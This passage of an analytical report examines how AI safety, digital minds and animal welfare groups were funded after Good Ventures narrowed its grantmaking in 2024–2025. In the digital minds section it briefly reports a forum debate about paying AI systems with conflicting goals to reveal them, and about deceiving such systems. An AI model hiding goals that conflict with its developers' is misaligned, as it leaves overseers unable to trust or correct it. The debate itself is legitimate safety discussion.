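The loss was significant but manageable for FAI. It spent $3.72 million in 2024 and took in $5.15 million, according to ProPublica's *The Foundation For American Innovation*, so the 2023 grant equaled about 15% of a year's spending. SFF soon gave more. It had granted FAI $189,000 in July 2023, according to a partial list of the fund's other grants on Longterm Wiki's page *Grant to Blueprint Biosecurity*. SFF's evaluators then recommended $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations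 Announcement* and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The increase between 2023 and 2025 was larger than the original Good Ventures grant.

FAI also had big donors for work unrelated to AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* (2025) lists $1.7 million over two years for a project on the future of the federal government. The Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) lists $165,000 for a podcast.

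The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) reported in its *Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2025) that its headcount nearly tripled in 2025. It was about to start the second round of its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, an eight-week course for people working in Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry. This may be the fellowship project, run by FAI's Sam Hammond, that Todd had said a year earlier could use more money.

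It is less clear that FAI's work on AI safety also grew. Good Ventures had paid specifically for that work, while SFF's grants were for general support, so FAI could have replaced Good Ventures' money and still done less work on AI safety. FAI also works on nuclear power, building permits and undersea cables, and some of its AI research is about building data centers faster.

Good Ventures still made much larger grants to AI policy groups it was willing to support. In April 2025 it granted $11.5 million over two years to a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). That is almost 12 times what FAI received in its two grants combined. The comparison does not prove political bias, because the think tank specializes in AI and FAI does not. But it shows how much funding a policy group might lose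 by falling outside the unclear limits of what Good Ventures will support.

### Too few proposals or too little money

Muehlhauser thought the limit hardly mattered in practice, because good proposals were scarcer than money. His team had spent years looking for right-of-center policy work and had found only a few projects that it expected to do enough about catastrophic risks from AI. He wrote that donors other than Good Ventures had millions of dollars available for this work, maybe tens of millions. He said his team had consistently been able to help such work find funding, and he urged anyone who wanted to start a conservative group focused on these risks to do so and apply.

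Habryka answered that the other donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy recommended to them, as Muehlhauser had written. Good Ventures still supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, though the two men disagreed about the exact share. Habryka therefore thought that a project had much worse prospects if Good Ventures wouldn't fund it, and that this gave founders and existing groups a strong reason not to work with the political right.

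Muehlhauser's two statements about the other donors are compatible, because he could recommend the same project to several of them. If five donors each turned down 70% of the projects they saw, and decided independently, a project would have an 83% chance of getting money from at least one. The chance would be much lower if the donors tended to dislike the same projects. Muehlhauser did not say how many right-of-center projects he had recommended or how many had found a donor. Habryka admitted he didn't know how often referrals succeeded, and said a figure of 60% would not surprise him.

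Money from other donors also works better for a new conservative group, which has no Good Ventures grant to lose, than for an organization that already depends on Good Ventures. Even if another donor pays for a conservative project, the established organization has to consider whether the project would endanger the rest of its budget. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures directly funded plenty of people who worked with Republicans, including Horizon fellows. This is good evidence that a group could meet with Republicans and keep its funding, but weaker evidence that it could do so while hiring mostly conservatives or arguing from conservative principles.

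Habryka also questioned how Muehlhauser could know that good proposals were scarce. He thought Muehlhauser mostly did not meet the people who could do this work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Habryka knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had eventually found funding, and thought Open Philanthropy's involvement had slightly hurt them overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team hadn't thought those projects were very good, and asked Habryka to refer promising people to him.

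The disagreement was mainly about why so few good proposals arrived. Habryka's explanation was that people who might have written proposals had decided it wasn't worth trying. Muehlhauser's description of the field suggests another explanation, that a mostly left-leaning field will produce few conservative founders whatever its donors want.

Application counts from before and after Good Ventures set its limit would help to separate these explanations, but Open Philanthropy has not published any. Muehlhauser's years of searching suggest that the shortage began before June 2024. However, he did not say when Good Ventures told his team about the limit, so some of the deterrence could also have begun by then.

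Good projects left without money would be evidence that funding was short. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) gives SFF's calculations of what its 2024 evaluators would have recommended with a bigger budget. FAI, listed under its old name of Lincoln Network, would have received nothing more from an extra $5 million and $180,000 from an extra $10 million, so the evaluators did not consider it badly short of money after SFF's grant. Todd, however, estimated that groups in the categories Good Ventures avoided faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the same round. He guessed that many of them had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money in the field. His estimates suggest a shortage, but they also cover rationality groups, digital minds and others, and he gave no separate figure for the right.

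The most direct evidence of deterrence would come from people who had dropped a plan for a conservative AI group because of Good Ventures. None spoke up in these exchanges. A change in the policy could also provide a test, because if founders had been holding back, more good proposals should appear once they believed that Good Ventures was open to them. (It relaxed the limit in October 2025.)

Muehlhauser was better placed to judge the proposals that arrived, and he was probably right that few were good. Some founders probably also stayed away, since anyone who believed Habryka's version of the rule would have had good reason not to apply, even if Muehlhauser's milder version was the true one.

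This strengthens the case for stating the limits openly. The commenter who had noticed that Muehlhauser's post didn't mention Good Ventures wanted such a dominant funder to do so. Muehlhauser replied that the information shouldn't change people's actions much, since money was not the bottleneck. But if the rumors exaggerated the limits as much as he said, silence was discouraging people from work that Good Ventures would have funded. Habryka thought the vagueness had also misled people in the other direction. He was confident that most readers of Muehlhauser's original post thought Good Ventures had no particular reluctance to fund the right.

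### After the 2024 election

In November 2024 the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures' grantees to work with Republicans even more as a result. The election also weakened one argument for the restriction. Before the vote, an AI safety researcher had argued on LessWrong that it could be reasonable to sacrifice a good deal of AI safety funding if this gave Open Philanthropy more political influence. The researcher believed that the election was extremely important for AI safety and that Open Philanthropy was right about which candidates were best.

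Habryka had rejected that trade at the time. He thought Open Philanthropy would have extremely little influence over who won. He also objected that it was avoiding one of the two major parties without saying so, which gave everyone else a false picture of the field. After the Republican victory, the trade looked worse even by the researcher's own reasoning, because any goodwill it had earned was mostly with the Democrats, who had just lost power, and the field still had few conservative groups.

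In 2025, one reader of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* defended the earlier focus on Democrats as the only approach that had a real chance of success. The reader thought Donald Trump would do whatever he was paid to do on AI, and that the people who wanted to speed AI up had more money. If that were true, additional conservative policy groups would have achieved little under the new administration.

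The experience of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is some evidence against such a bleak view. In an update for supporters, FAI said its scholars had helped shape federal law and executive orders in 2025. One of them testified to a House committee about loopholes in export controls on chipmaking equipment, and the energy secretary appeared at its gala. But most of the policy successes it described in detail concerned energy, university funding and government spending. This record shows that a center-right think tank could get policymakers in Washington to listen, but not that it could have persuaded the administration to act on the risks that Good Ventures had once paid it to study.

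## Digital minds, macrostrategy and invertebrate welfare, 2024 to 2025

Good Ventures' withdrawal mostly kept Open Philanthropy from starting new work in digital minds research, whereas it ended an existing grant to the Foundation for American Innovation.

People who study digital minds ask whether an AI system could be conscious or have experiences that go well or badly for it, how anyone could tell, and what people would owe it if so. Nobody has a reliable test. One approach is to check whether AI systems have features that researchers have proposed as indicators of consciousness. Legal scholars look at how the law might represent such a system, and social scientists use surveys and workshops to study how society might respond to AI that seems sentient. Others write guidance for AI developers, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund*. (Longview advises large donors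 and also runs funds of its own.)

### A program that never started

Berger did not say why he named only this area. His staff had hoped to start a program in it, so it illustrated the foundation's decision not to expand. Naming it may also have been easier because it didn't expose a charity that had just lost its main grant.

Nobody has said how big the program would have been, but even a small one would have mattered. Zach Freitas-Groff, who makes grants in this area for Longview, estimated in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025) that only a few dozen people worked on these questions full-time in May 2025. At an illustrative $200,000 a year per researcher, 1% of what Good Ventures paid out in 2023 would have supported nearly 30 researchers for a year.

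A new program would have found it harder to find 30 good researchers than to pay them. Longview called talent the field's top bottleneck, so the program would probably have spent its first years bringing people into the field. If so, the field's main loss in 2024 and 2025 was future researchers rather than finished research.

### Whether the question could wait

Besides his comment about worrying over *Terminator* scenarios, which he later took back, Moskovitz had practical reasons for leaving digital minds to another funder. As he understood it, the work did not need much money yet, and he hoped another funder would also take on the intellectual and communications work that came with it. He said Good Ventures was already more than fully occupied with AI safety.

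That last reason depends on digital minds and AI safety being separate subjects, which his critics disputed. Habryka expected the research to affect technical choices. He also thought a movement trying to control AI systems had gone wrong if it didn't ask whether those systems matter morally.

A forum user called Ozzie was skeptical of the research for reasons unrelated to publicity. Ozzie thought most of it could wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Ozzie expected little or no AI suffering before then, and thought people would be much better at reasoning about the problem afterwards. Ozzie also didn't expect early decisions to become hard to reverse. Someone replied that the same argument could once have been used to put off thinking about farm animals until cheap factory-farmed meat was everywhere and much harder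 to undo. Ozzie answered that AGI, unlike cheap meat, would itself help people work out what to do.

Another commenter accepted most of this but gave only about a 75% chance that there would be little AI suffering before AGI, which they did not find very reassuring. They also pointed out that "after AGI" could mean two years after, in the middle of an upheaval, with vast numbers of digital minds already running. Freitas-Groff similarly worries that society may soon create many systems whose nature it doesn't understand, and that early decisions about them may shape later ones.

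The same commenter made the most direct argument that the research bears on safety. AI systems may become capable enough to be dangerous while people are still in charge. During that period, developers might offer to reward an AI whose goals conflict with theirs for revealing the conflict and perhaps for helping to prevent other AIs from taking over. To make an offer worth accepting, they would have to know what the AI wants, if it wants anything.

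A skeptic replied that an AI would suspect a trick, since developers who learned its real goals could train them away. The skeptic thought it would be much easier to fool an AI into believing in a deal, even by altering its internal workings, than to offer a real one that it would believe. Ozzie disliked the idea of AIs holding property outside the law. The first commenter suggested that a foundation run by people who take promises very seriously could instead spend money on whatever the AI wanted. Ozzie still doubted that the situation would arise for a long time.

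The skeptic's problem is serious, but it is also a reason to start early, because a developer needs time to build a record of keeping promises. A bigger weakness is that the argument supports only part of the field. An AI could have preferences and respond to payment without feeling anything, so a developer could make deals with it without settling whether it is conscious. Ozzie made roughly this point, calling deals and AI sentience fairly separate issues. The critics were therefore right that some digital minds research is also safety research, which weakens Moskovitz's reason for leaving that research to someone else. The case for work on consciousness itself rests mainly on the moral argument, which Moskovitz had not disputed.

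### Who paid for digital minds research

Other donors came in slowly. On May 28, 2025, almost a year after Good Ventures' announcement, Freitas-Groff invited applications to a Digital Sentience Consortium, which Longview ran with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. It offered fellowships to established researchers, stipends to people who wanted to move into the field, and grants for practical projects, including new organizations. The research fellowships covered one to two years of salary, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

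Freitas-Groff planned to try many approaches and see which worked. He said there was no particular reason he should be one of the few grantmakers in this area, since he was an economist with no background in philosophy or computer science. He also described growing interest outside the field. For example, 22 of the 123 pages in the document Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models dealt with whether the models might matter morally.

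He did not announce a total budget, but after the round closed, Longview had about $2.5 million of vetted projects it could not fund. That figure is the best available measure of the gap the new donors did not fill, though it comes from a fundraising appeal, and the unfunded projects were presumably weaker on average than the funded ones. The $2.5 million is less than half a percent of Good Ventures' 2023 giving.

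Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that also works on preventing conflict and the misuse of AI, and it was an early investor in Anthropic. It gave away about $10 million in 2024, according to the grant directory Granted AI, and around $30 million in 2025, according to its EA Forum entry. Neither source gives the share that went to AI welfare. Its past recipients include New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program, Rethink Priorities and Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI sentience and wellbeing.

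Eleos seems to have managed without Good Ventures. According to Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a machine-written summary, it took in $762,200 in 2024 on an annual budget of $300,000, and no funder provided half or more of its revenue. A small group could therefore find several donors for this work even before the consortium existed, though finding one donor to fund a whole field would have been much harder.

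### Forethought and macrostrategy

Forethought works almost entirely on macrostrategy, so it is a useful test of Habryka's guess that Good Ventures was unlikely to fund such work. It researches how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, including how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. Its plans for 2026 also included research on deals with AIs, the subject of the forum argument, and it wanted funding to study digital rights and the governance of outer space.

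There is no public record of Good Ventures refusing to fund Forethought. Forethought reported in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. It did not say whether Good Ventures was one of those donors. Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so the appeal dates from that month or later, after Good Ventures had partly reopened to macrostrategy. The endorsement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff valued the work, but it does not show whether they could have recommended it to Good Ventures a year earlier.

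Forethought had enough money to continue at its basic level, which cost $4.1 million for 2026, until mid-December 2026. It asked for another $2.4 million to continue at that level until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well. It was hiring, and expected that a shortage of money might force it to take on fewer researchers than it thought best. In February 2026 it received $200,000 through a Manifund program in which chosen experts give out grants, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. That was about a twentieth of its basic budget for the year, so it still depended on much larger donors.

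### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities, which worked on both digital minds and invertebrates, is the clearest example of what Good Ventures would and would not fund. The group received $2,883,550 for research on farm animals in January 2024, five months before the announcement, according to Good Ventures' grant records.

That November, Rethink Priorities reported that Open Philanthropy was ending its support for the group's work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Open Philanthropy had funded most of that work over the previous 18 months. It would keep funding the group's core work on farmed animals at the same level, provided that none of the money went to projects on invertebrates or wild animals.

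This is the best evidence against applying Habryka's "blacklist" description to animal welfare. He had allowed for exceptions only for groups that did a little of the excluded work, and Rethink Priorities did a lot of it. Three of the five research areas its animal department listed for 2024 (insects, crustaceans and wild animals) were ones Good Ventures was leaving. Rethink Priorities still kept its funding for its other work. A year later, Open Philanthropy was offering to match unrestricted donations to the organization, according to Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*. Good Ventures seems to have treated the animal groups less severely than Lightcone, probably because Moskovitz doubted the value of insect work but did not object to the people doing it.

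Open Philanthropy continued to support work on fish, including with a $650,000 grant to the Fish Welfare Initiative in 2025. Oddly, the line between fish and invertebrates meant that a researcher could ask Open Philanthropy to fund a study of crowding on fish farms but not the same study on shrimp farms.

The Navigation Fund agreed to fund Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but not its work on shrimp or wild animals. In 2024 Rethink Priorities had found that about half of farmed shrimp die before they are old enough for slaughter. It also said it had helped persuade a major retailer to change its policies, which could affect 5 billion shrimp a year if the retailer follows through. The group's shrimp plans for 2025, which now had no secure funding, included approaching producers in Ecuador and working out how densely farms can stock shrimp without harming them.

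The dollar loss is hard to estimate because the January 2024 grant was for farm animal research in general, and Rethink Priorities did not publish the invertebrate share. The 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Rethink Priorities* include $180,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund for insect welfare policy and $50,000 from a small private foundation for invertebrate research. It is also unclear whether Rethink Priorities lost any existing funding for wild animal work. Wild Animal Initiative wrote that Rethink Priorities had not been receiving Open Philanthropy's money for that work. Both groups could be right if invertebrates accounted for nearly all of the combined total. Rethink Priorities would then have lost the chance of wild animal funding rather than an existing grant.

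Insect research was short of money even before Good Ventures left. On the day of the announcement, Fischer, Waldhorn and abrahamrowe (2024) launched a fund called the Arthropoda Foundation in *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science*. They wrote that ordinary science funders would not pay for such research and that effective altruists concentrated on advocacy. Their explanation did not depend on Good Ventures' decision, though some grantees already knew about the decision by then. Daniela Waldhorn also wrote Rethink Priorities' November report.

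The EA Animal Welfare Fund, a small fund that pools donations from many people, estimated in November 2024 that it could use another $6.3 million, partly for areas that other grantmakers had dropped, according to its *Payout recommendations from April to October 2024*. In the second half of 2025 it gave Rethink Priorities $214,678, mainly to pay someone to lead that organization's work on neglected animals. This was almost a quarter of the $944,428 listed in the fund's *July to December 2025* report.

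Greig said in late 2024 that Rethink Priorities had raised some replacement money for digital sentience but had no long-term commitments. The work continued, and for 2026 the organization planned a core budget of $7.5 million and a new AI Cognition Initiative. It was also starting a fund for projects on neglected animals. By then Good Ventures had reopened to digital minds, so these plans don't show what Rethink Priorities could have done if Good Ventures had stayed away.

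### How quickly other money came for animals

The Navigation Fund moved much faster on animals than on digital minds. Within about five months of the announcement, it had made a non-binding commitment to replace Open Philanthropy's recurring grants to the excluded animal groups through the end of 2026. It could easily afford this, with about $1.3 billion in assets and spending that rose from $5 million in 2023 to $39 million in 2024, according to Grantable's *Navigation Charitable Fund*. It also had a short list of groups to consider, and Open Philanthropy had already investigated all of them. Digital minds had few existing grants to take over, so the new donors had to find people and projects first.

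The Navigation Fund's money comes from Jed McCaleb, one of the three donors who Habryka had argued came to the field because of its unusual ideas. The rescue fits that argument and Moskovitz's hopeful prediction that people with more conviction would take over these areas equally well. But wild animal welfare had not been a priority for the fund before Open Philanthropy left, so it may have acted mainly to keep good groups from losing their funding.

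New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program had almost no funding gap. It received a final $200,000 in July 2024, recorded in Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*, and The Navigation Fund then promised about $200,000 a year for another year and a half. Wild Animal Initiative expected about $1 million to cover the second half of 2026, after its Open Philanthropy grant ran out.

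Neither arrangement replaced the expected growth. Before the cut, Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to maintain or slightly increase the group's funding, give more to the university program, and start funding new projects, such as a trial of birth control for city rats. The Navigation Fund planned no further grants for wild animals until at least 2027.

Wild Animal Initiative also made cuts long before it ran out of money, to avoid a sudden drop in spending when its Open Philanthropy grant ended. For 2025, it planned to give outside researchers $670,000 instead of $2 million. Its income from other donors had already fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023. Before The Navigation Fund's commitment was certain, it also pointed out that even if a new donor could replace the money, the funding would be less secure, because nobody else had ever supported the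 field on that scale and a new donor might soon stop.

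## How other funders responded, mid-2024 to 2025

No funder is known to have promised the AI groups what The Navigation Fund promised the animal groups. The AI groups' best alternative was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which ran its only 2024 grant round in the second half of the year, soon after Good Ventures' announcement.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two rounds

SFF had expected to give out $5 million to $15 million of Jaan Tallinn's money in that round, but its evaluators recommended just over $19 million. Todd, one of the 12 evaluators, wrote that the total grew because there was so much worth funding, which he attributed partly to Good Ventures' withdrawal. He may be right, but SFF had also slightly overshot its estimate in late 2023, before the withdrawal. That earlier round came to $21.29 million by SFF's count, including $9.62 million through Lightspeed Grants.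 The overall total therefore didn't rise in 2024, though without Lightspeed it rose from about $11.7 million to nearly $20 million.

In SFF's process, each evaluator estimates how valuable a grant to each applicant would be and how quickly the value of additional dollars would fall. Tallinn decides how much of his money each evaluator allocates. SFF says the system favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes. A controversial group with a few strong supporters can therefore do well. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two evaluators had asked to disown the recommendation publicly.

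Todd named six organizations in the categories that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Three appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant tables for 2024 and 2025. The other three (SPARC, CFAR and Non-Trivial) appear in neither, though they may not have applied.

| Group | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 | Part of the 2025 sum that depended on matching donations |
|---|---|---|---|
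| Foundation for American Innovation | $518,000 | $777,000 | None |
| Lightcone | $513,500 | $1,311,000 | $500,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| All three | $1,085,500 | $3,695,000 | $1,892,000 |
| Share of all SFF recommendations | 5.7% | 10.8% | |

The 2025 round was much larger, at $34.33 million against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million, and the three groups' share of it nearly doubled. But about half of their money came as matching pledges, which SFF introduced that year and which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Each group chose its own matching rate. To collect its whole pledge, MIRI had to raise $1.39 million elsewhere by the end of 2025, and Lightcone had to raise $2 million by the end of March 2026. SFF also rated applicants higher if they accepted a pledge, so some of the increase was a reward for taking on the risk of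 not raising the matching money. Without the pledges, the three groups' total still rose by two thirds, to $1.8 million.

MIRI's total from SFF grew almost thirtyfold in a year, and nearly all of the 2025 money came from one panel of three evaluators. A different panel might have given MIRI very little, as the 2024 panels did. This suggests that SFF can be an unpredictable replacement for a funder that makes two-year grants.

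SFF had been funding Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation before June 2024, so not all of this money was a response to the withdrawal. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended about $1 million for the two combined, less than Good Ventures had been paying each year for LessWrong alone.

SFF did more to fill gaps that Good Ventures had left for other reasons. In 2024 it recommended $2.77 million for the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, about two and a half times as much as for the three groups in the table. Todd wrote that neither was getting money from Open Philanthropy, but he did not include them among the June exclusions. SFF recommended another $1.08 million for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Todd thought many think tanks outside the United States avoided American money.

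The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also published its calculations for a larger 2024 budget so that other donors could use them. With another $10 million, the Center for AI Safety would have received $640,000 more and MATS, the research training program, $440,000 more. SFF listed every group that would have gained at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of what it had asked for. Lightcone and MIRI are not on the list, which is odd in Lightcone's case because it was so short of money. The evaluators may have thought more money for Lightcone would do little good, but many of them had to recuse themselves from judging it. Todd also warned that the evaluators had put less thought into how they would spend a larger budget.

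### Why the funding bar rose

Todd estimated that the excluded groups could reach only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money and that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. He did not say what he was comparing them with, but presumably meant groups that Good Ventures would still fund.

A made-up example shows how one donor's departure can raise another's funding bar. Suppose a large donor has $6 million, a small donor has $2 million, and every project costs $1 million. The areas both donors like contain eight projects, which would do 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units of good. An area the large donor is about to leave contains four more, which would do 10, 8, 6 and 4.

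While both donors fund every area, their $8 million pays for the eight best projects, five in the shared areas and three in the other one. Every project that meets the bar of 6 units of good gets funded.

Then the large donor leaves one area. Its $6 million now goes to the six best projects in the shared areas, the weakest of which does 5 units of good. The small donor spends its $2 million on two projects in the abandoned area that do 10 and 8 units. A project now has to do 8 units of good to get funded in the abandoned area, but only 5 in the shared areas. The project that would do 6 units therefore gets nothing, even though the large donor is funding one that does 5.

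In this example, 25% of the money is available to the excluded projects, which matches Todd's guess, and their bar is 1.6 times the large donor's, which is near the bottom of his range. The total loss is only 1 unit out of 64 because the small donor moved all of its money to where it was most needed. If it had kept spending half of its money in the shared areas, it would have funded a project worth 4 while the one worth 8 went unfunded.

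Both of Todd's figures are guesses, and he did not publish his reasoning. The 25% is lower than his other numbers might suggest. He wrote that Good Ventures supplied more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and if it supplied only a little more than half, an excluded group could still have applied for nearly all of the other half. For the 25% to be right, Good Ventures must have supplied about three quarters, or some of the other donors must have avoided the same groups. The second is quite plausible. Muehlhauser, who posts on the forum as lukeprog, wrote in November 2024 that Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his organization advised.

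The estimate of the bar also depends on how good the evaluator thinks the excluded projects were. An evaluator who admires LessWrong will conclude from its struggle for money that the bar is very high, while someone who thinks it overrated will see nothing wrong with the same budget. Todd had read the applications and compared them with others in the same round, so his opinion deserves more weight than most, but other evaluators might have given quite different multiples.

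### Small funds and individual donors

Todd concluded that donors should find a category they believed in that Good Ventures would not fund, and look for gaps there. In the example above, the next $1 million does 6 units of good in the abandoned area and 4 in the shared ones.

He also saw openings for donors who had no interest in the excluded areas. A group that depends on one funder is fragile, so a second donor helps even if the first is willing to pay. Open Philanthropy was also short of staff, and he thought it could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and anything urgent. Small donors could act as "angel donors", supporting a project early, then passing it on to Open Philanthropy once it had shown promise.

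Most of his specific suggestions were not on the June list. He would have been happy to see SecureBio, which works on biological risks, get $1 million instead of the roughly $250,000 SFF gave it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had not received Open Philanthropy money recently, and its computing costs were growing very fast. Among the groups Good Ventures had dropped, he mentioned Lightcone, Non-Trivial (which was $1 million short), and a fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation.

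At least one person acted on the post. Within about a week, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who owned OpenAI shares, commented that Todd had convinced him to sell $200,000 more of them than he otherwise would have, so that he could donate quickly. He didn't say which groups he would give to. That sum is more than a third of what SFF recommended for Lightcone that year. Lightcone's own appeal, then under way, was another sign that individuals would give.

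Other commenters suggested funds for donors who did not want to choose projects themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the Long-Term Future Fund, especially for donors who were less optimistic about policy work. Austin Chen recommended Manifund's program, in which chosen experts often fund individuals or very new projects. He offered to recruit more of these experts for anyone giving more than $50,000 a year.

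These funds were better suited to a researcher who needed six months' salary than to an organization like Lightcone, which had a payroll and a mortgage. They also needed donors. In the 2024 round SFF recommended $90,000 for Manifund and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which also makes small grants, so some of the money that looked independent was Tallinn's. There is no good count of how much small funds gave to the groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

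### Open Philanthropy looks for other donors

Open Philanthropy was meanwhile looking for donors whose giving would be significant next to Good Ventures'. Its first big success, unrelated to AI, was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which it launched in September 2024 to fund work against lead poisoning in poorer countries. The fund's partners had committed $104 million to be spent by the end of 2027, according to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was later renamed. The donors included the Gates Foundation and Lucinda Southworth, who had suggested a pooled fund.

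In December 2024, Open Philanthropy hired Liz Givens, an experienced fundraiser, as its first director of partnerships. Open Philanthropy said donors could join a pooled fund, add money to one of its existing programs, or ask for advice on particular grants. It said it would also help new philanthropists choose causes to support. It usually worked with people who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year.

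For AI safety, Coefficient Giving mostly gave advice and did not pool money because, as its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (published in October 2025 under the organization's old name, Open Philanthropy) explains, a policy group's influence depends partly on who funds it. A conservative think tank is more persuasive if its donors are recognizably conservative, and a group working on European policy is better off with European money, which are advantages that a pooled fund in San Francisco would lose.

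The article asked for donors who could give at least $250,000 a year, and said that Open Philanthropy could typically offer them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures was making. One reason was that Good Ventures turned down some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Another was that many groups wanted to limit the share of their budget that came from Good Ventures. If a group insists on getting at least half of its money elsewhere, each dollar from a new donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures.

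This range overlaps with Todd's and comes from people with access to far more grant proposals, but it isn't an independent check on his estimate. It covers several advantages besides being able to fund the groups that Good Ventures had excluded, and it appeared in an appeal to donors, who are more likely to give if they expect to beat a large foundation. Still, it suggests that more than a year after the withdrawal, Open Philanthropy's staff saw valuable work that Good Ventures would not pay for and nobody else had fully funded.

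By then Open Philanthropy was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety. In November 2024 it had claimed a similar number for catastrophic risks as a whole. Muehlhauser wrote at the time that his colleagues had helped move tens of millions of dollars over the previous year from donors other than Good Ventures to groups working on these risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently left. This is the clearest statement that Open Philanthropy found replacement money for groups that the June decision had cut off, but he did not name them or say how much they received.

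No other donor on the scale of Good Ventures had yet been found. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 43% chance that effective altruism would have another donor in 2026 on the scale of Good Ventures in 2020.

When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it also began turning its programs into funds that several donors could join. It had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the figure had already more than doubled in 2025. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) gave the final figure for 2025 as over $200 million, out of more than $1 billion in total. Much of this money went to causes other than AI safety. The two largest pooled funds were for lead poisoning and economic growth, and the public totals do not show how much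 went to AI.

### What it meant to say that Open Philanthropy was funding something

As more donors joined, people began to misunderstand each other when they said "Open Philanthropy is funding X." The phrase had been clear enough when Good Ventures paid for almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended. By late 2024, it could mean that Good Ventures was paying for X, that another donor was paying on Open Philanthropy's advice, or just that the staff thought X was good and were looking for someone to pay.

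Habryka proposed that everyone stop using the phrase. He pointed out that Muehlhauser himself had written that Open Philanthropy had "given" more to global health than to AI, although it had not directly given money to either. Habryka thought grantees mainly needed to know what Good Ventures would pay for. Muehlhauser agreed about the phrase and said his team was changing how it talked.

Open Philanthropy's public grants database had the same problem. It generally left out grants by other donors, so it was almost identical to Good Ventures' own list. If Good Ventures dropped a group and Open Philanthropy then helped it find another donor, the database would make it look as if Open Philanthropy had abandoned the group. In its March 2025 review, Open Philanthropy said that the database was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work and that it might retire the database.

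### The dispute over 95%

Habryka accepted that other donors existed but thought they were too small to matter much. He wrote that at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures, and that this would probably continue. Muehlhauser replied that the claim wasn't true, including for his own AI policy team.

Habryka offered to bet that the share for 2024 would be above 90%. He wanted to count other donors' money only to the extent that Open Philanthropy had caused them to give it. He conceded that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance, which he knew less about. Muehlhauser replied with a link to an example and said he would rather not spend more time on the argument.

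The figures Habryka gave in response closely match those of the Lead Exposure Action Fund. He put Good Ventures' share of the pool at about 20%, which left about $20 million a year from everyone else for four years. He gave Open Philanthropy half of the credit for raising that, or $10 million a year, which came to less than 2% of the roughly $600 million a year he compared it with, the amount Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. He calculated that Open Philanthropy would need three projects of that size every year to get other donors above 5%. Even with full credit for the $20 million, the other donors' share would be about 3%.

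He described the fund accurately. Good Ventures' *Lead Exposure Action Fund* records a commitment of $20 million over four years. That is 19% of the $104 million, which leaves $21 million a year from the other donors.

Four months later, Open Philanthropy reported that other donors had supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024. Whether this supports Muehlhauser depends on what "raised" includes. If the 15% includes all $84 million that other donors promised to the lead fund over four years, that fund accounts for most of the roughly $100 million behind the figure. Counting only one year of those promises would lower the other donors' share to about 6%. Also giving Open Philanthropy half of the credit, as Habryka did, would lower it to about 3%.

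Habryka's 95% was therefore a reasonable estimate for the whole organization in 2024, by his method of counting. His method treats the four years fairly, because money promised for 2027 doesn't pay salaries in 2024. His discount for credit is harder to defend. The 50% was a guess, and the discount measures how much Open Philanthropy changed what other donors did. A charity looking for money has less reason to care whether a donor would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice.

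But the figure for the whole organization is very weak evidence about AI funding. Neither lead poisoning nor the malaria charities that took up much of Good Ventures' budget were ever in dispute. For an AI policy group, the relevant figure was the share of funding from other donors on Muehlhauser's team. His direct knowledge of that share makes his denial credible, but he did not publish it, so readers can't tell whether it was 10% or 40%.

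Habryka's prediction that the share would stay at 95% looks worse. In the 2025 totals, other donors account for about a fifth of the money. Getting that down to 5% would require discounting about four fifths of their $200 million, either as promises for later years or as money they would have given anyway.

### Whether a new donor could be independent

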